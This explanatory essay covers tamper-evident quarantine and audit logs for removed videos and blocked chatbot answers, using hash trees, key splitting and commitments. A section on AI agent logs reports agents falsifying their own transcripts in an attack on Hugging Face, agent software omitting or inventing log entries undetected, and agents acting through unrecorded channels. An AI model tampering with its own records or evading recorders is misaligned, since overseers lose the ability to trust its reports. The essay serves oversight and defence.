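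A severity label determines how long the company keeps the video. The periods below are only examples. No law sets such a scale, and in Europe the company would have to justify each period under data protection law.

| Severity | Examples | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Spam, an insult | 30 days |
| Medium | A street fight, a gun for sale | One year |
| High | A possible killing, torture, a planned attack | Ten years, with a review every two years |

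The execution video gets the high label. If the software is unsure about an item, it should apply the longer period until a person checks it.

Three weeks later, a prosecutor obtains a preservation order for the whole channel. The company puts a hold on every quarantined item from it, and the deletion software checks for holds before it destroys anything. The order makes no immediate difference to the execution video, but it saves a clip of parked trucks that may help identify the armed group's unit. The software had labelled that clip as low severity and would have deleted it nine days later.

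The release rules set out who can see what. A prosecutor with a warrant might get the video and the uploader's details, while a researcher studying the classifier's mistakes might get only scores and decision records. Each release creates a record of who received the item and on what legal ground. If the media centre wins an appeal, the platform restores the video and its comments.

If no hold remains after ten years, the company destroys the key. It removes personal details from the decision record, keeps the rest, and records the deletion.

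### A blocked AI answer

Suppose a chatbot writes a recipe for poison and a filter blocks the answer before the user sees it. The quarantine then holds the only copy of the draft. The company encrypts the request and the draft with separate keys, because an investigator will often need only the request. The decision record includes the settings, the filter's score, the versions of the model and filter, and confirmation that the draft never reached the user.

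Severity depends more on the request than on the draft. The company might keep the same recipe for 30 days if a student asked one question about garden chemicals, but for ten years if the user named a neighbour he wanted to kill. A user's deletion request would end the retention period early unless a hold or another legal duty applied.

If the police send a preservation order, the company puts a hold on both the request and the draft. With a warrant, the police can then read the request, and a toxicologist can examine the draft on a computer that does not allow copying. Someone checking the filter's accuracy gets a random sample of drafts without the users' names.

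When the retention period ends, the company destroys both keys. It could destroy the draft's key much sooner if an investigator could still rerun the request on the same model.

### How a hash tree exposes a change

Decision records are of little use if the company can quietly rewrite them. A hash tree makes rewriting detectable by combining the hashes of many records into one. With four records, it looks like this:

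```
          root
         /    \
       AB      CD
      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D
     |    |  |    |
     1    2  3    4
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of records 1, 2, 3 and 4. The software hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D together to get CD, and hashes AB and CD together to get the root.

Suppose the company publishes the root on Friday. A month later, an employee edits record 3 so that it no longer mentions a government's request to remove a video. C changes, so CD changes, and so does the root. Anyone who kept Friday's root can see that it no longer matches.

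The root has to be somewhere the company cannot alter it, such as a newspaper or the servers of several other organisations. Otherwise, someone who controls the storage can change a record and recompute everything that depends on it, as *AuditWeave* (2026) points out for a simpler kind of log.

An auditor can check one record without the whole log. To check record 3, she needs the published root, the record's position, and two hashes, D and AB, which are called an inclusion proof. She hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the log when the company published that root.

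Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) tested a similar tree on a log of 80 million events. A proof for one event took about 3 kilobytes, partly because the tree also held searchable details. With a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, the same proof might take 800 megabytes.

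An auditor can also check that a growing log still contains its old records. If the company adds records 5, 6 and 7 to a log of four, the new root combines the old root with one hash that covers the three new records. An auditor who kept the old root needs only that hash to confirm that the first four records are unchanged.

### What website certificates have taught log operators

The best-known public use of hash trees is Certificate Transparency, a system for checking website certificates. A certificate is a digital document that a browser uses to confirm it has reached the real website. If an issuer gives a site's certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the site. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs, which return signed receipts, and a browser can refuse a certificate without them. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested.

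Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out version 2.0 of the system in *RFC 9162* (2021). They warn that a dishonest log could show different people different trees, each of which would pass every check. People therefore need to compare the roots they receive. A company that publishes roots for its removals should likewise send the same root to several organisations that talk to each other.

The logs have also failed by accident. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray, made the Yeti 2022 log unusable. Andrew Ayer, who monitors such logs, explained that the operator could not repair it because nobody can construct a record that produces the incorrect hash. According to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), the failure had no effect on web users. Browsers do not depend on a single log, but a quarantine with only one copy of a video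 would lack that backup. In September 2022 the operator reported that it did not think the Yeti database was recoverable (Rowley, 2022, *Yeti CT log database issue*).

*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, a presentation by Ayer, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate. Ayer recommends that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored a new root. A platform should likewise keep its ordinary copy of a video until both the file and the decision record are safely stored.

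Another log closed after its operator found that someone might have obtained its signing key (DigiCert, 2020). An intruder with that key could issue convincing receipts for entries that were never in the log. The company should therefore keep the key that signs its roots on a different system from the log.

### Why a perfect log can still be incomplete

A hash tree can show that nobody has changed its entries, but not that the platform entered everything it removed. If a platform removes 1,000 videos and records only 900, all 900 inclusion proofs will still be valid.

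*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why signing a log cannot reveal what was left out of it. An AI agent that sends two emails with permission and logs both produces the same log as one that also sends a third without permission and leaves it out. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the third email was sent, and needs a record from someone else, such as the mail server that delivered the emails.

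An experiment with AI agents shows how much difference a separate record can make. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. The researchers made one such program leave out an AI model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The program protected its log with a hash chain, which still verified without error in all 28 runs.

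They also found an unintended gap in SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents. When a model asked to use several tools at once, the program rejected the request and recorded neither event. For this or one other reason, it left something out in 19 of 28 runs. Reading the log more carefully doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers made one change to each of 115 logs, the most reliable AI reader identified 49% of the altered logs, and panels of three people identified 37%.

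Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the program and compared it with the log to find events the log had left out and entries that had been invented. In a test with rules they had set beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. The test took place in a controlled environment, but the result is strong because the method doesn't depend on a reader noticing something odd.

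An AI system should never be able to write to the only log of its own actions. If it malfunctions or someone takes control of it, whatever caused the harm can also corrupt the evidence. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file, which malicious add-ons can overwrite. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in some of their own transcripts.

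None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Ordinary computer security already has rules for this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in a US government standard, one for dividing duties between people and one for protecting audit records from being changed or deleted.

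A platform can apply the same principle to removals. The moderation software records each decision, while the web server, run by a different team, counts the pages it has stopped showing. For a chatbot, the filter records each blocked draft, and the server that sends replies to users counts its error messages. If the number of records differs from the server's count, something is missing.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing recorders outside AI agents at points such as tool calls and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 4,017 follows entry 4,015, an investigator knows that entry 4,016 is missing. But if an agent finds a channel without a recorder, its actions there leave no gap in the numbers.

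### Splitting the key

If only the company holds the key to its quarantine, its staff can browse the contents, and a thief needs to break into only one place. An outside body with the only key may lose it. Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* solved both problems by splitting the key into shares. In a two-of-three scheme, any two shares recover the key, and one share alone reveals nothing about it.

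The method hides the key in the equation of a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random number, here 5, and forms f(x) = 7 + 5x. It keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11:

| Holder | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 12 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 17 | 6 |
| x = 3 | 22 | 0 |

The key is the value of the line at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 have the values 1 and 6, so they know the line rises by 5 per step. To go back one step, they subtract 5 from 1 and get −4, which is equivalent to 7 modulo 11.

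Holders 2 and 3 have 6 and 0, a change of −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Going back two steps of 5 from 6 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 have 1 and 0, a change of −1 over two steps, which is 10 modulo 11. Each step is therefore 5, and going back one step from 1 also gives −4, or 7.

Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1. For every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that point. Since the software picked the 5 at random, all eleven keys remain equally likely. A real key has dozens of digits, and instead of 11 the software uses a prime number larger than the key.

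For the execution video, the holders might be the platform, an independent archive and a court-appointed trustee. For the poison recipe, the AI company, a safety regulator and an independent evaluator could each hold a share. In both cases the company can neither open the item alone nor block a lawful request by refusing to cooperate. Shamir warned that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse it, which is a good reason not to require all three shares.

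Any two holders could also misuse the scheme together, so the holders should have different owners. For war footage, they should not all be within reach of the same government. Each item needs its own key, so that opening one video does not open the rest. Separate keys are practical because a million 32-byte shares take up only 32 megabytes.

The holders can replace their shares without changing the key. If the software draws a new line, f(x) = 7 + 3x, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 1, and later steals the second holder's new share, 2, would calculate a key of 0 instead of 7. The holders should replace their shares and destroy the old ones whenever one of them is hacked or leaves the scheme.

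Splitting the key controls who can read the video, but it does not protect the encrypted file. A company that holds the only copy can still delete it, and the video would then be lost even if all three holders had kept their shares of the key safe.

### Deleting an item by destroying its key

Copies of a deleted file may survive in backups and on old disks. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, the company can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this cryptographic erase and describes it as common for encrypted storage media.

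In a two-of-three scheme, at least two holders must destroy their shares and any backups, along with any complete copy of the key. If only one does so, the other two can still open the video. Any two holders could also destroy evidence early. Holders should therefore announce each deletion in the log a few days in advance, so that the third holder has time to object.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for AI agents that derives all its keys from one master secret. The log stores the encrypted content apart from the hashes, and an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets keys for only those three. This limits access well, but destroying one event's key would not delete the event, because anyone with the master secret could derive the key again. A quarantine that relies on destroying keys needs an independent random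 key for each item.

Nobody can prove that no copy of a key exists. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that destroying a key does not help if it has already leaked, and that someone may eventually break the encryption. A draft of NIST's guide to destroying data, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), included a sample "Certificate of Sanitization". A signed certificate makes a named person answerable for the deletion, though it is not a mathematical proof.

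An outsider can, however, check that the company did not delete more log entries than it should have. In a method Crosby and Wallach call safe deletion, each record the company must keep is marked, and a branch of the tree is marked if any record below it is. If only record 3 is marked, CD is marked and AB is not. The company may then discard records 1 and 2 as long as it keeps the hash AB with its "unmarked" label. An auditor can verify from the root that the discarded branch contained no marked records.

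The mark is part of the hash, so the company cannot add it later. This suits a severity label, which the software sets at the start, but not a preservation order that arrives three weeks later. The company has to record the order as a new entry, and an auditor has to check deletions against these entries separately. The method also depends on the company setting the marks honestly.

### Why a plain hash can reveal a private message

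The log may hold a hash of a message long after the company has destroyed the key to the message itself. If the message is short, someone may be able to guess it and check the guess against the hash.

Suppose a comment under the execution video named the person who filmed it, one of the town's 5,000 residents, in the form "Filmed by [name]". The comment is gone, but its hash is still in the public log. The armed group hashes "Filmed by" with each resident's name and looks for a match. An ordinary computer can do this in less than a second.

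A randomised commitment prevents this. The software generates a random 32-byte value, hashes it together with the comment, and puts only the resulting hash in the log. The random value stays in the quarantine with the comment. An auditor who has both can check that they match the log entry. The armed group cannot test its guesses, because it would also have to guess the random value, which has 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. When the company deletes the comment, it also destroys the random value.

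The EDPB's guidelines concern blockchains, which are shared logs that are very hard to change, but a published hash tree raises the same problem. The EDPB considers hashes made without a secret random value generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain. It prefers that the data be stored elsewhere, with only a proof of its existence on the chain. Even a hash made with a secret random value counts as personal data until the company destroys that value.

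A plain hash is usually safe for a video, since nobody can guess millions of bytes. It is also more useful than a commitment, because police who find a copy years later can still match it. With a commitment, they could not match it once the company had destroyed the random value. A company should therefore use commitments for messages, names and AI prompts, and may keep plain hashes for footage of serious crimes.

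### Who should hold the material

| Holder | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Already has the item and its metadata | May delete evidence against itself, or go out of business |
| A regulator | Can inspect the company and impose penalties | Gives a government access to private material |
| An independent custodian | Has no stake in what the item shows | Needs steady funding and legal permission |

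Only the company can act within seconds, so the quarantine has to start there. Quarantined chatbot conversations should usually stay with the company, since every extra copy increases the danger to the user. A regulator can hold a share of the key and inspect individual items without storing everyone's conversations.

War footage needs a second copy outside the platform. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop an untrustworthy operator from destroying records it holds, and recommend keeping copies on other systems. A regulator is a poor choice to hold the copy if its government's soldiers may appear in the footage. An independent custodian would be better, and could store the encrypted file without being able to open it.

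American law restricts what companies may disclose, and it is unclear whether giving someone a file they can't read counts as disclosure. Until a court or legislature settles the question, a company could give the custodian the published roots and a share of each key.

### Tests an auditor could run

The auditor can begin by having colleagues upload 100 staged videos that break the platform's rules, using ordinary-looking accounts. She can never use real abuse images. A month later, she asks the platform for the videos it removed. Suppose it removed all 100 and can produce every one. If the quarantine were losing 3% of removed videos, the chance of that result would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true loss rate is probably lower. For a chatbot, she can send requests that the filter should block. The company must not be able to recognise the test accounts, or it could treat them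 with special care.

Next, she looks for missing drafts. If the chatbot's server has sent 10,000 error messages for blocked answers and the quarantine contains 9,940 drafts, 60 are missing. She should also look for drafts without a matching error message, which may be duplicates or fabrications. If one team controls both counts, a match between them is only weak evidence that the record is complete.

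To test retrieval, she picks 50 quarantine numbers at random from different years. The company and one other holder must produce readable files with matching hashes within ten days, the normal deadline for a European production order. This test can reveal failed disks, lost key shares and video formats that nobody can play any more.

She should also test deletion. A planted item past its deletion date should be impossible to open, even from a backup. Another, placed under a mock preservation order a day before its deletion date, should survive.

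Zhao suggests that auditors report a company's claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. A single missing video contradicts a claim that the company quarantines everything it removes. If the company has lost the server's count for March, the claim is undecidable for that month, and the auditor should report the lost count as a separate failure. Zhao also proposes testing the audit method by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and checking whether auditors reach the right verdict. Nobody appears to have run that test yet.

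These tests help only if someone acts on the results. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a prototype for recording AI policy decisions, notes that logging can support oversight but does not by itself satisfy a duty of oversight.

### What can go wrong

A quarantine puts a company's most harmful material in one place. Encryption and split keys make a theft less damaging, but staff have to decrypt an item to release it, and anyone in the room can then photograph the screen. The decision records should refer to uploaders by number, with the names in a separate encrypted file.

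Wrong severity labels may be the most common failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million removed videos show serious crimes. The software labels 90% of those as high severity, along with 2% of the rest by mistake. The company would keep 20,880 videos for ten years, of which only 900, or about one in 23, show a serious crime. It would delete the other 100 videos of serious crimes within a year. A lower threshold would save more of those 100 but also keep many more private videos that nobody needs.

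Human reviewers could correct many of these labels, but they would have to watch the videos. Where possible, they can work from small black-and-white stills instead, and they should have shorter shifts and access to counselling. Investigators should search the decision records first and open a video only if its record looks relevant.

The law generally forbids an independent custodian from holding images of child sexual abuse, so the quarantine software has to send these images down their separate legal route and leave only a decision record in the ordinary system.

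The log itself adds little processing time, storage or expense. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so a million records would take up about half a gigabyte. Publishing roots for 100,000 events on a public blockchain cost $2.30. Storing video for ten years and paying people to review it would cost far more.

### Which parts exist

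| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hash trees with public roots | In use for website certificates |
| Deletion by destroying keys | In use for encrypted storage |
| Key splitting | Established method; no known use for removed content |
| Encrypted log of AI actions with separately released keys | Prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Outside record to check an AI agent's log | Tested by Dai and colleagues |
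| Planted violations to test the audit method | Proposed by Zhao |
| The complete quarantine | No company is publicly known to run one |

A company could start with the decision records. It could put a randomised commitment to each one in a hash tree and publish the root every week. This would reveal no user's content, and the company could no longer rewrite its reasons for a removal without risking discovery.
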